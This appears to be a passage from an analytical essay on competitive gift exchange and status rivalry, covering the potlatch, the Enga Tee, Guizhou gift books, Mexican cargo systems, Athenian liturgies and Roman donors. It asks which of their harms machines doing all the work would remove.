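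So high positions became less scarce, yet rivalry for them grew fiercer. Mauzé attributes this to epidemics, which left seats without an obvious heir. Noble families tried to keep these seats by giving them to young boys or women, or by having one person take several. Gifts that had once only confirmed an heir could now decide who got the seat. From the 1870s, lesser chiefs and newly rich men held their own potlatches and spent heavily to make up for their weaker claims by birth. A chief had once needed the support of his whole kin group, but a man with wages needed only his close family and a few people who owed him favors.

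A new rank also appeared, the Eagles, who received their gifts before the chiefs did. It may have been a way for the newly rich to get ahead of the old nobility. Mauzé thought it more likely that the chiefs had created the rank themselves, because some chiefs were Eagles and the chiefs controlled who else could join. If so, they admitted the newly rich to keep some control over them.

### Did the potlatch replace war?

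Helen Codere's *Fighting with Property* (1950) gives the best-known explanation for the growth of the potlatch. She argued that the Kwakwaka'wakw had always pursued prestige that they had to keep proving against rivals. They had once won it through success in war and headhunting, but later "nothing counted but successful potlatching." Her evidence included the potlatch songs, which were full of war imagery, and coppers with names such as "War" and "Cause of Fear." She also noted that potlatches became larger and more frequent as war disappeared.

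Competition had intensified from about 1849, but the wars ended between 1860 and 1865, when the colonial government sent gunboats. The end of war therefore cannot explain the first stage of growth, though it could help explain why potlatches later drew in whole tribes. Mauzé cautiously suggested that giving had become the only remaining outlet for aggression between tribes. She also mentioned a more practical connection. A warrior who killed an enemy could take his titles, and raids brought in slaves and food. When the wars stopped, ambitious men could no longer gain titles this way and had more reason to seek them by giving potlatches.

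Masco (1995), in *It Is a Strict Law That Bids Us Dance*, objected that a century of theories about the potlatch, Codere's included, had underestimated the effects of colonization. His study focused on how colonial rule and death affected the beliefs behind the gifts. Codere had set out to trace how contact encouraged some tendencies and held back others, but she treated the pursuit of prestige as a constant force that contact redirected. Masco's objection is serious because colonization, not wealth, caused both the empty seats and the forced peace.

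Trade goods explain why hosts could give away thousands of blankets, but not why so many people suddenly had a title to compete for. Trading posts, epidemics and gunboats all arrived within a few decades, so nobody can say how large the potlatch would have grown from wealth alone.

### The ban and the Cranmer potlatch

Canada's ban on the potlatch took effect in 1885. The government thought the custom kept Indigenous people from becoming "civilized," according to U'mista's account, which draws on the Cranmer family's memories. At Christmas 1921, Dan Cranmer held what may have been the largest potlatch ever recorded on that part of the coast. The Advocate (2021), a legal magazine, reports that 300 to 400 people were invited to Village Island, out of sight of the police. If most came, they may have made up a third of all living Kwakwaka'wakw. Cranmer's helpers brought in the goods at night.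 His wife's family first returned the property he had given them at the marriage, and he then gave it away along with canoes, motorboats, pool tables, sewing machines, violins and cash.

Informants wrote down the names of people who attended the potlatch. By then the law covered any ceremony at which people gave away goods or money, but officials had rarely enforced it before William Halliday took charge of the district, according to The Advocate. Police arrested 45 people for offenses including dancing and receiving gifts, and more than twenty went to prison. Others avoided prison by promising to stop potlatching and by handing over their masks and other regalia. According to Knowledge Network's *Potlatch ban ends*, officials took 450 items, and Halliday sold many of them to collectors in New York.

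Codere later dated the end of her "Potlatch" period to 1921, according to ABC BookWorld. But the police had intervened by then, so the date does not show that rivalry had ended on its own. Potlatches outlasted the ban, which was dropped from the law in 1951. By then they were about more than rank, and Mauzé describes how holding one had become an act of resistance, which wealth cannot explain.

### When the valuables became cheap

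Trade blankets made giving easier for people who had not been important before. Pearl shells had a similar effect in highland New Guinea, where they had been scarce because long chains of traders brought them from distant coasts. Among the Melpa, who live around Mount Hagen, east of the Enga, big men controlled the supply and used the shells in an exchange called moka.

Moka grew out of payments to enemies for men killed in war. A man gave to a partner in the opposing clan, and the partner tried to give back more than he had received. Suppose Ru gives Wai ten shells and Wai later gives Ru twenty. Ten of these clear the debt and ten are a new gift, so Ru now owes ten. If Ru then gives twenty, Wai owes ten again, and the gifts don't have to grow. But if each man tries to beat the last gift by half, ten shells become about 76 after five returns. In the Tee, partners did not have to give back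 more than they had received, and they cooperated to keep the pigs moving. In moka, the giver and the receiver were also rivals, and Wiessner and colleagues compare it to the potlatch in this respect.

Among the Enga, anyone could raise pigs, which made it hard for the great leaders at the eastern end of the Tee exchange network to stay ahead. They promoted pearl shells because only men with distant contacts could get them, and included them in marriage payments, war compensation and a fertility cult with a parade of shells. The shells had much less appeal at the western end, where leaders wanted pigs and axes. So even before Europeans arrived, the eastern leaders had responded to the abundance of one valuable by competing with a scarcer one.

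Shells, once scarce around Mount Hagen, became common after prospectors and officials arrived in the 1930s and flew them in to pay for food and labor. The established big men lost control of the supply, and by the 1970s Melpa men were giving cash instead of shells in moka, their ceremonial exchange. Among the Enga, shells, steel and cash from Europeans allowed more men to become leaders. The colonial administration also appointed and paid local officials, who didn't have to win supporters as earlier leaders had. The greater supply of valuables opened the competition to more people and, for a while, made it larger. The Tee, the Enga exchange cycle, expanded rapidly for two decades after contact.

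In the early 1940s, after epidemics, frost and famine in western Enga, the sons of a man named Aina began a cult that promised giant pigs, pools full of pearl shells, and riches for all. Its followers gave up the old rituals and slaughtered two-thirds of the region's pigs. Australian patrols and influential big men stopped the cult when it reached Wabag, in central Enga. The big men disliked the idea of a society in which everyone was a big man. The promised wealth never came, and people who had few pigs left exchanged feathers, salt and forest goods until the herds recovered.

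### Wealth, conquest and epidemic

The Enga provide the best evidence that new wealth can enlarge prestige competition without conquest, because most of the Tee's growth came before 1934. Population growth contributed to the expansion because crowding made peace payments necessary, but the new crop had partly caused that crowding. The later decades are a poorer guide because missions ended the cults that had coordinated the Tee, and a colonial ban on warfare in the 1960s reduced the need for compensation.

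Even among the Enga, wealth alone was not enough to produce such large exchanges. Many other highland peoples also adopted the sweet potato and had big men, feasts and competition for status. Among those in the western highlands, only the Melpa developed exchanges on the same scale. Wiessner and colleagues attribute the difference to the Enga's old trade routes, their chains of credit, and their custom of paying enemies for peace. Similarly, on the northwest coast, Mauzé observed that Kwakwaka'wakw potlatches of the late nineteenth century were extravagant compared with those of other peoples in the region, although colonial rule had by then reached every Indigenous community in British Columbia.

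In all of these cases, people still cared about standing after they grew richer, and their rivalry generally grew. When one valuable became easy to get, they gave more of it or turned to another. The effects on everyone else varied. The Tee spread live pigs among thousands of families and replaced the Great Wars, while the later potlatch weakened the kin groups and tribes that had once prepared their feasts together.

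The last Tee cycle to cover most of the network began in 1978 or 1979, and attempts to start another failed. Young people had found other interests, and a career in government or business now offered a better route to wealth and influence. Many of those careers would be gone in a society that no longer needed human labor, so the Tee's end is little help in predicting what would happen after automation.

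## Who did the work, who fell into debt and who was shut out?

At a Tee festival, the crowd looked for the man with the longest row of pigs. Women had done most of the work to raise them, which took five years or more for a large pig. On the northwest coast, some of a chief's workers were slaves, whom he could give away at a potlatch along with blankets. Machines would take over the work, so it matters how much of the harm in these systems came from the labor and how much from the giving.

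### Slaves as workers and as gifts

In March 1803, people from Nootka Sound, on the west coast of Vancouver Island, stormed the ship *Boston* and killed all but two of the crew. One survivor, the nineteen-year-old armorer John Jewitt, spent more than two years as a slave of Maquinna, the leading chief. Jewitt kept a short journal, which a professional writer later expanded into a popular book that Jewitt sold door to door.

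Donald (1985), in *Captives or Slaves?*, compared Jewitt's experience with that of John Gyles, an English boy whom the Maliseet captured in Maine in 1689. Gyles went cold and hungry when his captors did, and he did much the same chores as a Maliseet boy. Jewitt forged metal goods for Maquinna but also had to haul wood and water, which chiefs did not do, and there is no sign that Maquinna went hungry when Jewitt did. In most of native North America, captives gradually joined a family, and their children were ordinary members of the society. But at Nootka Sound, chiefs traded slaves for goods or other slaves and included them in marriage payments.

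Jewitt estimated that Maquinna had about fifty other slaves and that lesser chiefs had up to twelve each. If his figures are even roughly right, at least 15 to 20 percent of the people under Maquinna's leadership were slaves. Jewitt wrote that only men with titles could own slaves. (He also claimed to have had six himself, in the same paragraph in which he complained about having to cut his own firewood.)

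Farther south, around the Columbia River, many slaves were women and children, according to the historian Maxine Berg. They preserved salmon, fetched wood and water, and cooked, while male slaves built canoes and houses and fought beside their owners. So slaves probably prepared some of the food that made winter feasts possible. Owners also collected slaves as wealth and gave them away at ceremonies.

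In his 1997 book, Donald argued that slavery was central to these societies because slaves provided labor and were major items of exchange. Boas, Codere and other ethnographers had treated it as fairly unimportant. Donald thought this was partly because chiefs from the late nineteenth century onward played down a practice they knew outsiders condemned. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, since silence about slavery could mean either that it was rare or that it was embarrassing.

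In his review of Donald's *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America*, the historian Christon Archer accepted that slavery existed along the coast but doubted its scale. Donald had "low confidence" in some of his own figures. Archer wondered how small groups could have controlled so many slaves while moving between seasonal villages. He also noted that few eighteenth-century visitors described anything like a major slave trade, and suggested that the trade may have grown later, when epidemics were already disrupting these societies. Archaeology has not settled the matter. In *Slaves, Chiefs and Labour on the Northern Northwest Coast*, Ames (2001) traced an elite on the northern coast back about 3,000 years but found slavery much harder to document. He still concluded that slaves had produced at least some of the wealth that supported high rank.

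Slaves could neither host a potlatch nor attend one as guests. But among the Carrier at Alkatcho, inland from the coast, a freed slave who became rich enough could hold a potlatch and become a noble. In Alaska, though, other Tlingit still looked down on former slaves and their children in 1914, after slavery had ended.

Machines would have ended the need for someone like Jewitt to haul wood, but they would have been a poor substitute for slaves in other uses. Chiefs gave slaves away, and sometimes killed them at a funeral or to mark a new house. Power over other people is a positional good, so it would have stayed just as scarce even if machines had made firewood free.

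### The women behind the pigs

Studies from the 1970s, cited by Wiessner and colleagues, found that Enga women spent about six hours a day on gardening, pigs and household chores, while men spent nearly four on clearing land, fencing, building and similar work. The figures leave out childcare for women, and war, ritual and exchange for men, so they show that women did most of the daily work but not that men had more free time. Men spent a good deal of their remaining time on activities that could make them famous.

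In *Women in Between*, Marilyn Strathern, who studied the Melpa, described women as producers and men as transactors. In *The Production of Inequality*, Lisette Josephides argued that gift exchange among the Kewa, another highland people, helped conceal men's control over women's work. The Enga evidence supports part of this criticism. Only men competed in public, and a leader could increase his supply of pigs by marrying more wives. He usually married the daughters of other leaders first, but his later wives might come from ordinary families and spend their time gardening and raising pigs. Pendaine, the famous Tee organizer, had only one wife because she told him she could do all the necessary work herself, and she did.

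Enga women took part in the exchanges as well as supplying labor for them. Husbands and wives discussed who should get their pigs, and the women led the animals to the ceremonial ground and tied them to the stakes. At some festivals a speaker called out the names of the women who had raised the largest pigs. Women also connected the clan they were born into with the one they married into, and their influence grew as the exchanges grew.

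A few women became leaders. The best known was Takime, born around 1911. She was the daughter of a Tee organizer, so she began with good connections. Her husband died in a war when her sons were small. She put on a man's apron to build fences and make public speeches, then changed back into women's clothes to look after her children. She built up a workforce much as the male leaders did, by paying bridewealth for eleven "wives," who worked for her household and later married men in her clan.

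Machines that fed the pigs would have spared Enga women years of drudgery. But women had a say over the pigs they raised, and they might have lost it if machines had done the raising. Something similar could happen to anyone whose influence in a household or town comes from doing work that others depend on.

The burden also fell unevenly between districts. In western Enga, where the soil was poorer and the valleys steeper, people supplied pigs to the big exchanges farther east and envied the wealth there. Some elders were dismayed at how many pigs were needed for ritual and politics, and at the fights over pigs and garden land that followed.

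### Equal chances and leaders' sons

Enga men were supposed to start out equal. Each had a right to clan land, support from his clan and help with the payment for a bride, and could then try to make a name for himself. In 2006 Wiessner asked people in 11 clans about 41 past leaders. All but one came from a line of leaders, and the exception had been a great leader's right-hand man. The people she interviewed were shocked when they realized this, according to her preliminary report (Wiessner, in *Connecting the connected*).

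Leaders' sons gained their contacts by traveling with their fathers. Organizing a Tee cycle could mean a year or two of visits to 50 or 100 clans, along routes where a stranger might be killed. On these trips, a son also learned the routes and heard advice his father did not give in front of others. His parents also tried to arrange a useful marriage for him. In Wiessner's sample, 45 percent of leaders' sons married leaders' daughters, as did all but one of the sons who became great leaders themselves.

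The leaders also kept others out deliberately. If a man from an ordinary family stood up to speak about the Tee, they told him to shut up. If he tried again in another clan, they sent word to their partners there, and those partners asked him in public who he thought he was.

The sample probably makes it look easier for a son to succeed his father than it was, because it was built around remembered leaders and missed families whose sons had failed. Even so, nearly half the sons in it became ordinary men. Talent clearly counted, but it was rarely enough for someone from outside these families. Wiessner and colleagues concluded that pressure from the community prevented leading families from keeping power to themselves. They quote a saying that a great leader's son should take a poor man's daughter as his second or third wife, so that wealth would spread. Such a marriage helped her relatives.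 An ordinary man could still become a local leader, but he had almost no chance of organizing the Tee.

Wiessner thought that once colonial rule had opened the top positions to sons of ordinary men, competition became uncontrollable and caused the Tee to collapse. If she is right, the old exclusion had also kept the number of rivals manageable.

She compared the Enga with the Ju/'hoansi, San foragers who had almost no property to leave to their children and who humbled anyone who tried to get ahead. Their gift partnerships, called *hxaro*, were insurance, because someone in trouble could take their family to a partner's camp and stay as long as necessary. People spent an average of 3.3 months a year in their partners' camps. They had an average of 16 partners each, ranging from 2 to 42. About 45 percent of partnerships were inherited.

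Children of well-connected Ju/'hoansi could not count on doing as well as their parents. In a sample of 28 people, 16 had parents with unusually many exchange partners for their age, and seven of those 16 matched their parents. Three of the four people whose parents had few partners did better than their parents. The sample is small, but it suggests that contacts can pass down a family even where wealth does not, though far from automatically. If machines made material inheritance less important, parents in the imaginary town could still pass on their contacts to their children.

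### Loans, returns and a petition

A potlatch host often borrowed part of what he gave away, and Boas reported that people lent blankets at high interest. Many readers did not distinguish these loans from the gifts and concluded that each guest had to return double what he had received. The anthropologists Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer objected that the two were separate transactions. Borrowers owed interest, while guests were expected to give something in return but did not have to double the gift.

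Who ended up in debt depended partly on whether guests had to return double or only what they received. If a host borrowed 100 blankets for a year at 100 percent interest and gave them all away, he would owe 200. If his guests had to return double, he could eventually repay his lender, and the guests would supply the extra 100. If they returned only what they received, he would be 100 blankets short, and his family would have to find the rest. Universal doubling could not have lasted long, since a single blanket would have become 1,024 after ten rounds.

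Once gifts are separated from loans, the potlatch looks less like a way to trap guests in debt, but people still saw a chief who was late with his return feast as a debtor. Archer lists poverty and debt among the reasons that common people on the coast enslaved themselves. He does not connect those debts to potlatches, so they are not evidence that potlatch gifts led to slavery.

In 1883, Tsimshian and Nisga'a chiefs from Port Simpson, Kincolith and Greenville petitioned the Canadian government to suppress the potlatch, which they described as a practice of "many Indian Tribes on the Coast." All three places had Christian missions, and missionaries also wanted the potlatch stopped. The missionary William Duncan had written in 1875 that it was "by far the most formidable of all obstacles" to making Indigenous people Christian.

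The chiefs who signed the petition may have had their own reasons for wanting a ban. A chief who stopped giving potlatches while his rivals continued would lose standing, and a ban on everyone would solve that problem. The petition doesn't show how much this mattered to the signers, or whether the poorer people in their communities agreed, but it does show that officials and missionaries were not the only opponents of the potlatch. The government's ban did not give people an orderly way to leave the system, because anyone who had given in the expectation of a return could now go to prison for collecting it.

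### Gift books in rural China

Families in rural Guizhou, a poor province in southwestern China, write down every gift they receive at a wedding, funeral or other big occasion, because they will have to repay it when the giver holds one. For *Peer Effects, Risk Pooling, and Status Seeking* (2012), Chen, Kanbur and Zhang photographed the gift books of three villages for 2000 to 2009 and combined them with three surveys, each covering more than 800 households across 18 villages. The combined data show who gave how much to whom and the families' incomes, which the Enga and potlatch histories lack.

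Between 2005 and 2009, gifts and festivals rose from 8 to 17 percent of household spending. Poorer households spent a larger share on them, and that share grew faster. Gift spending increased by 18 to 45 percent a year in the three villages, while consumption per person grew by about 10 percent. The average gift at a groom's wedding rose from about 42 yuan in 2000–2004 to 91 yuan in 2009, adjusted for inflation.

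Hosting a celebration cost a family even more than attending other people's. In 2000 a groom's family typically spent nearly five times the area's average yearly income per person on a wedding. By 2009 it spent about ten times that income, and the guests' gifts covered only a fifth of the bill.

Chen and colleagues tested whether families gave gifts to insure themselves against bad luck, to keep up with their neighbors, or to gain status. Imitation is hard to detect because neighbors often behave alike simply from having had the same harvest. But the guests varied from one occasion to the next, so the researchers could see how a household's gifts changed depending on who else attended. They found strong evidence for imitation and status-seeking and little for insurance. Poor families with sons gave a larger share of their income than rich families with sons, because brides were becoming harder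 to find and a reputation for poverty could leave a son unmarried.

An earlier analysis gives the size of the effect. Chen (2011), in *Accounting for Social Spending Escalation in Rural China*, estimated that when a household's peers gave 1 percent more per occasion, the household gave between 0.13 and 0.34 percent more. Call this number $b$. If something led every household to raise its gifts by 1 percent, and each then responded to the others, the total increase would be

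$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b},$$

or about 1.15 to 1.5 percent. On these figures, imitation enlarges an increase but cannot keep gifts growing by 18 percent or more every year. Something else had to keep pushing, such as higher incomes or the competition for brides. Chen and colleagues also found that gifts escalated after a few families came into unexpected money. Those families gave more generously, and everyone else had to follow.

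That is a warning for a society that hands out the income from machines. But the windfalls in Guizhou went to a small group, and an equal payment to every household might have a weaker effect. The villages also differed. In one, where most people were from the Buyi minority and kept Catholic customs, residents took part in public celebrations without a heavy burden of gifts.

The harm to poor families is harder to measure than the spending. The fall in food's share of household budgets from 48 to 42 percent while gifts rose does not show that anyone went hungry, because food usually takes a smaller share as people grow richer. *In rural China, gift-giving is an increasingly costly competition*, by Bulte, Wang and colleagues, cites better evidence from research on births. Poor mothers who had conceived in months with more weddings and funerals had more babies with low birth weight and more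 children with stunted growth. Families don't choose when their neighbors die, but weddings may cluster in seasons that affect births for other reasons.

Bulte and colleagues also report that some families borrowed money or sold blood to pay for gifts. Low- and middle-income households that spent more on gifts were less satisfied with their lives, while rich households showed hardly any such link. This is only a correlation. The competition may hurt poor families most, but they find it hard to give up the relationships that gifts maintain because they have the fewest other ways to get through a bad year.

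Funerals can put families under similar pressure. Anne Case and her colleagues found that households in a rural part of South Africa felt obliged to bury their dead in a style that matched the family's standing, and some borrowed to do it.

### Which harms would machines remove?

Machines could remove the economic reason for forced labor and most of the drudgery of preparing a feast, but not the wish to command other people. The Enga leader Lambu was too heavy to leap along his row of pigs to show how well things had gone, so one of his servants had the job of doing it for him. A machine could have fed the pigs, but Lambu valued the leaping more because a person did it. Lambu's son remembered the servants as "generally satisfied," though he was not a neutral witness.

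Hunger would be easy to prevent if everyone received food directly. If people received money instead, the Guizhou evidence suggests that some would spend part of it on gifts, and poor families might still cut back on other things. Guaranteed meals would not relieve gift debts, because what a family owes depends on what its neighbors give. If everyone in the imaginary town could afford a lavish wedding present, a modest one would look worse than before.

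Shame would probably survive too. At potlatches in Alkatcho, visiting chiefs enjoyed making the host's speaker drink fish oil until he vomited. He had enough to eat, but his humiliation was part of the entertainment. A society with plenty of food could still hold feasts where some people's role is to be laughed at.

The biggest improvement might be that people could leave the gift exchange with less to lose. A poor family in Guizhou that stops giving risks losing help in a bad year and its son's chances of marriage. Machines could replace the help, which would make it much safer to stop, but they could not find the son a wife, so parents who cared about that would still feel pressure to give.

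## How have festivals and other customs limited status rivalry or put it to use?

A family that cuts back on gifts when others don't loses standing, so many communities have made common rules about who pays, how much, and for what. In Mexican villages, people took turns paying for feasts at customary prices. Athens made its rich men pay for warships and choruses. The Ju/'hoansi foragers of the Kalahari made fun of good hunters. These customs all needed people to enforce them, and a post-labor town might not have the same enforcers.

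### Taking turns to pay for the saints

Frank Cancian's anthropological study *Economics and Prestige in a Maya Community* (1965) describes the religious offices of Zinacantán, a Maya township in the highlands of Chiapas, in southern Mexico. A man held one of these offices, called cargos (Spanish for "burdens"), for a year without pay. He carried out its rituals and bought the food, drink and candles for the saints' feasts. The cargos formed four levels, with fewer posts toward the top, and a man had to serve at one level before moving to the next. Between posts he went back to his fields for some years to pay off his debts and save.

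Some cargos cost a few hundred pesos and others several thousand. Everyone knew roughly what each one cost, and Cancian found that cost mattered most to the prestige of most posts. Padilla Pineda, in *Sistema de cargos, intercambio ceremonial y prestigio*, quotes Cancian's definition of this prestige as the deference and respect a man received for serving. A rich man could aim for an expensive post and a poorer man for a cheap one, and their neighbors could compare their careers.

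In Zinacantan, Mexico, men who wanted a post in a future year put their names on a waiting list. The lists are among the records behind Cancian's collection of field data, *Politico-Religious Organization and Economic Change in Zinacantan, Mexico, 1952-1987* (1992). A waiting list calms rivalry because a man who wants a post that someone else has claimed has to wait for it and cannot get it sooner by offering a bigger feast.

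Custom also held down the size of the feasts. *Religious Festivals and Economic Development* (Montero and Yang, 2022) quotes a historian as saying that festival expenses in the colonial Valley of Mexico were "fixed by custom and agreement" and hardly changed from year to year. In Guizhou, by contrast, families spent more on gifts every year. But fixed expenses were hard on sponsors after a bad harvest, and some villagers had to sell land. In Santiago Yaitepec, in Oaxaca, 28 sponsors spent an average of 4,566 pesos each in 1973, or about $2,200 in 2020 dollars. In villages with this system, 10 to 15 percent of households typically served each year.

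Many men wanted the prestige of office, while others gave in to social and occasionally physical pressure. According to one ethnographer, reluctant appointees typically said of their office, "it robs me of time and money, but the people chose me."

An attempt to limit festival spending helped create the custom of households taking turns paying for festivals. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, local governments in the Valley of Mexico spent three-quarters of their yearly revenue on festivals. In the 1790s the colonial government capped what they could spend. The festivals continued, with households paying instead.

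Anthropologists have disagreed about what the spending achieved. George Foster, who worked in Tzintzuntzan, Michoacán, thought it leveled wealth. Villagers there saw land, health and honor as existing in fixed amounts, so one family's gain looked like another's loss. A man who spent his surplus on a feast reassured his neighbors. Cancian found that men in Zinacantán did not ruin themselves permanently. Those who were ahead at one level increased their lead, and the cargos made their wealth respectable. Brian Hayden and Rob Gargett went further. They did not believe that anyone would go bankrupt for prestige alone, and argued that sponsors expected to profit, because feasts created debts that benefited the men at the top.

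Cancian's records of individual careers are strong evidence against leveling, at least in Zinacantán. They are less useful against Hayden and Gargett, since a man might join a waiting list for esteem or for something he hoped esteem would bring him later. Padilla Pineda objected that all three accounts treated prestige as a by-product of economics and neglected what the sponsors said. In Ocumicho, a P'urhépecha community in Michoacán, sponsors said they gained "respect." The Spanish word stands for two P'urhépecha words, one meaning reverent conduct and the other meaning recognizing each other's faces. Any number of people can recognize one another in this way. Foster likewise thought prestige was the one good that villagers did not consider limited, although only a few men could hold the most expensive cargo.

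### Too much money, and too little

Cancian predicted that growing wealth would break the system in Zinacantán. The number of men who could afford a cargo was rising faster than the number of cargos, so he expected some to spend their money on trucks, radios and education instead. These already carried prestige among ladinos (non-Indians) and would gradually gain it in Zinacantán too. His later book, *The Decline of Community in Zinacantan*, described how men turned away from the cargos as wage work and trade grew.

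The sponsorship system collapsed for the opposite reason in a Zapotec town in Oaxaca that O'Nell and O'Nell call Escalerita in *"Blowing" Family Savings Zapotec Style*. The town had 8 to 15 sponsorships a year, and a man had to have held five before he could become town president. After the Mexican Revolution, civil offices lost importance and the town grew poorer. Fewer men volunteered, so a committee named sponsors more often, and more of the men it named refused. In 1950 the president abolished the obligation to serve, despite considerable opposition.

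The economy later recovered, but the town did not bring the cargos back. The authorities charged each household for public works instead, sometimes in proportion to its wealth. Residents got a full primary school, an all-weather road, a deep well with a pump, and electricity. They also began to buy things for themselves. Escalerita had no radios in 1950, about twenty in 1971 and at least forty in 1981. By then, nearly everyone thought paying for a feast was foolish. The tax replaced the useful part of the old giving without exhausting anyone's savings, but it did not bring anyone the year of honor that came with a cargo.

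A post-labor town would be closer to Zinacantán. If machines cooked the food and made the fireworks, every household could afford to sponsor the feast, so paying for it would no longer distinguish anyone, though giving up a year of one's own time still might. The town could also create more offices if residents were willing to honor many more saints.

### When the feast falls at harvest

The effects of festivals on a community are hard to measure because rich and poor places may celebrate differently for other reasons. Montero and Yang avoided part of this problem by using the timing of patron saint festivals in Mexico. Most Mexican towns have a patron saint, often chosen centuries ago, and the Catholic Church sets the saint's day. Planting and harvest dates depend on the local climate, so the feast happens to fall when farmers most need their time and money in only some towns.

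The researchers compared 1,593 municipalities in the part of Mexico that once formed the core of New Spain. They counted a festival as badly timed if it fell in the 30 days before the best date for planting maize or the 30 days after the best date for harvesting it. They used calculated growing seasons and the official saints' days because a town might have moved its celebration or planting to suit itself. Towns showed no tendency to avoid the busy months, and those with badly timed festivals were generally similar to the others in land, climate and early population.

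Household income was roughly 20 percent lower where the feast coincided with planting or harvest. Maize yields were lower too, and more people still worked in farming. Festivals a month or two away from the busy periods had no clear effect, which supports the explanation that feasts took labor and money from the fields at the wrong moment. The gap probably built up slowly. If one town grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than another, then after 200 years its income will be larger by a factor of

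$$1.001^{200} \approx 1.22.$$

Few people would notice such a difference in their own lifetime. Population figures suggest that it appeared some time between 1650 and 1900.

The same municipalities had less inequality and stronger social ties. The gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of earnings was smaller by about 13 percent of its average. People were more religious and went to more meetings of groups such as parents' associations and community improvement groups. These social effects were modest, around a fifth to a quarter of the usual variation between individuals, and they are less certain because the survey covered only 131 municipalities. Inequality may also have been lower partly because there were fewer ways to get rich.

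Nearly every municipality in the study had a festival, so the results show the effects of bad timing but not whether festivals in general help or harm. In a post-labor society, the economic loss would mostly disappear, because machines could harvest maize during a procession.

The social benefit might disappear with it. Montero and Yang suggest that a feast at harvest time is a costly signal, an act that reveals a quality because people without that quality would find the sacrifice too great. Someone who leaves a ripe field to carry a saint through the streets is probably devout. If machines bring in the harvest, joining the procession reveals much less. Montero and Yang's other explanation is that poverty kept people religious, and machines would remove poverty too. But people may simply have enjoyed one another's company, in which case more free time should help.

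### Warships, choruses and an offer to swap estates

Under the cargo system, ordinary farmers took turns carrying the burden, whereas Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE placed it on its richest residents through public duties called liturgies. One man might recruit, train and costume a chorus for a play, while another might command a warship for a year and pay to keep it in service. Festivals alone required about a hundred sponsors a year.

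Many sponsors spent more than they had to. The speechwriter Lysias wrote a defense for a man who listed spending of 3,000 drachmas on a tragic chorus and six talents on seven years of warship duty. (A talent was 6,000 drachmas, and a skilled worker earned about one drachma a day.) The man claimed that the law had required less than a quarter of his total spending. Another of Lysias's clients admitted that he had given generously so that jurors would think better of him if he were ever tried. Choruses also competed for prizes, and a winning sponsor could put up a monument to himself. Sponsors competed as openly as hosts at a potlatch, but their spending provided the city with ships and plays.

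Rich men still had a reason to hide their wealth, and Athens had no tax office that could find it. The city relied on their rivals instead, through a procedure called *antidosis*, or exchange. Suppose the city assigns a warship to Ariston, who thinks that Bion is richer and has no valid exemption. Ariston can challenge Bion to take over the duty or exchange estates with him. If Bion agrees to the exchange, Ariston receives Bion's property and pays for the ship from it. If Bion refuses both, a jury decides which of them must pay. While a challenge was open, each man could inspect the other's property and seal his storerooms, and both had to hand over sworn inventories.

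The offer made a false accusation expensive. Suppose Ariston's estate is worth $a$, Bion's is worth $b$, and the duty costs $c$. Bion keeps $b-c$ if he takes the duty and gets $a$ if he exchanges, so he prefers to pay when $b-a>c$. Ariston would have $a-c$ left without a challenge. If he challenges Bion, he has $a$ if Bion pays, or $b-c$ if they exchange. If Bion is richer, Ariston gains either way. But if Bion is poorer, he will exchange, and Ariston will end up with less than if he had not challenged him.

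Real challenges were more complicated. In one speech attributed to Demosthenes, the speaker accuses his opponent Phaenippus of breaking the seals on his storerooms and handing in his inventory late. Demosthenes himself faced a challenge to pay for a warship or exchange property when he was about to sue the guardians who had squandered his inheritance. An exchange would have transferred his lawsuit along with his property, so he paid for the ship. Historians doubt that many complete exchanges took place. The threat of one was probably enough to make people settle or go to court.

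The procedure also depended on unequal wealth. If everyone in the imaginary town received the same income from the machines and owned little else, $a$ would equal $b$ and nobody would gain from a challenge. The procedure could still be useful if a few families owned most of the machines.

### Did the donors' power cost more than their gifts?

Sponsorship could help a man into high office. In 415 BCE Alcibiades argued that he deserved to command an expedition against Sicily, and cited his chariot teams at Olympia and the choruses he had paid for. The Athenians gave him the command jointly with Lamachus and Nicias, and Nicias was another celebrated sponsor. The expedition ended in catastrophe. (Nicias had opposed it, so generosity was not always a sign of bad judgment.)

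Even so, Athenian citizens kept considerable control over their donors. The assembly could reject a rich man's advice, and large juries of ordinary citizens could fine or exile him. My comparison of costs and benefits would be different for people without a vote. Nicias is said to have rented out a thousand slaves to the silver mines. At the reported rate of one obol a day each, they would have earned him about ten talents a year. Their labor paid for part of the choruses he gave to the citizens.

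In the cities of the Roman Empire, rich people gave baths, theaters, games and banquets, and the cities honored them with statues and inscriptions. In *Bread and Circuses*, the French historian Paul Veyne rejected the idea that donors were mainly bribing the poor to stay out of politics, and argued that they gave largely to express and display their superiority. Arjan Zuiderhoek studied the cities of Asia Minor, now in Turkey, in *The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire*. He concluded that the gifts were small compared with the donors' wealth and that the cities' economies did not depend on them. Giving was most common when wealth and power were becoming concentrated in a few families, and Zuiderhoek thought it helped make that concentration acceptable.

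Donors also chose what to give, and they liked buildings with room for an inscription. When Pliny the Younger governed Bithynia, in northwestern Asia Minor, around 110 CE, he found that the unfinished theater at Nicaea was cracking, though the city had already spent a fortune on it. Private donors had promised colonnades and halls for it, but nobody could add them until the theater was sound. When donors handed out cash or food, councilors often received more than ordinary citizens.

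A man who promised a building in return for an office legally owed it to the city, and under some conditions so did his heirs. Crowds could put just as much pressure on the rich. When grain became expensive in Prusa, also in Bithynia, a mob marched on the house of the orator Dio Chrysostom, who then denied in a speech that he was hoarding any. By the fourth century, emperors were repeatedly passing laws to stop city councilors from escaping their duties, which had become much less attractive as an honor.

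The Athenian system was probably better than the Roman one, at least for citizens. Athens could compel a gift, choose what it would be, and still vote against the giver. A Roman city usually had to accept what its leading families offered, and those families also ran the council. The difference would matter in any society where a few people own the machines, because their festivals might be generous and still deprive everyone else of a say in public decisions.

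### Gifts in the desert, paid for elsewhere

Burning Man is an annual event in the Nevada desert where tens of thousands of people build a temporary city and burn a large wooden figure. Its co-founder Larry Harvey wrote down ten principles in 2004, including giving without expecting anything in return and opposing advertising, sponsorship and commerce. Participants give away meals, drinks, massages, bicycle repairs and enormous works of art. A camp can become well known for serving good, free pancakes to strangers every morning.

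People pay for nearly all of this before they arrive. A standard ticket cost $575 in 2024, and people also paid for vehicles, fuel, costumes and camp dues. Organizers have sold ice at the event, and for many years they sold coffee too. In 2024, tickets failed to sell out for the first time in more than a decade, although about 70,000 people still came. That autumn, the nonprofit that runs the event said it needed about $20 million in donations by the end of the year because sales of its more expensive tickets had fallen short.

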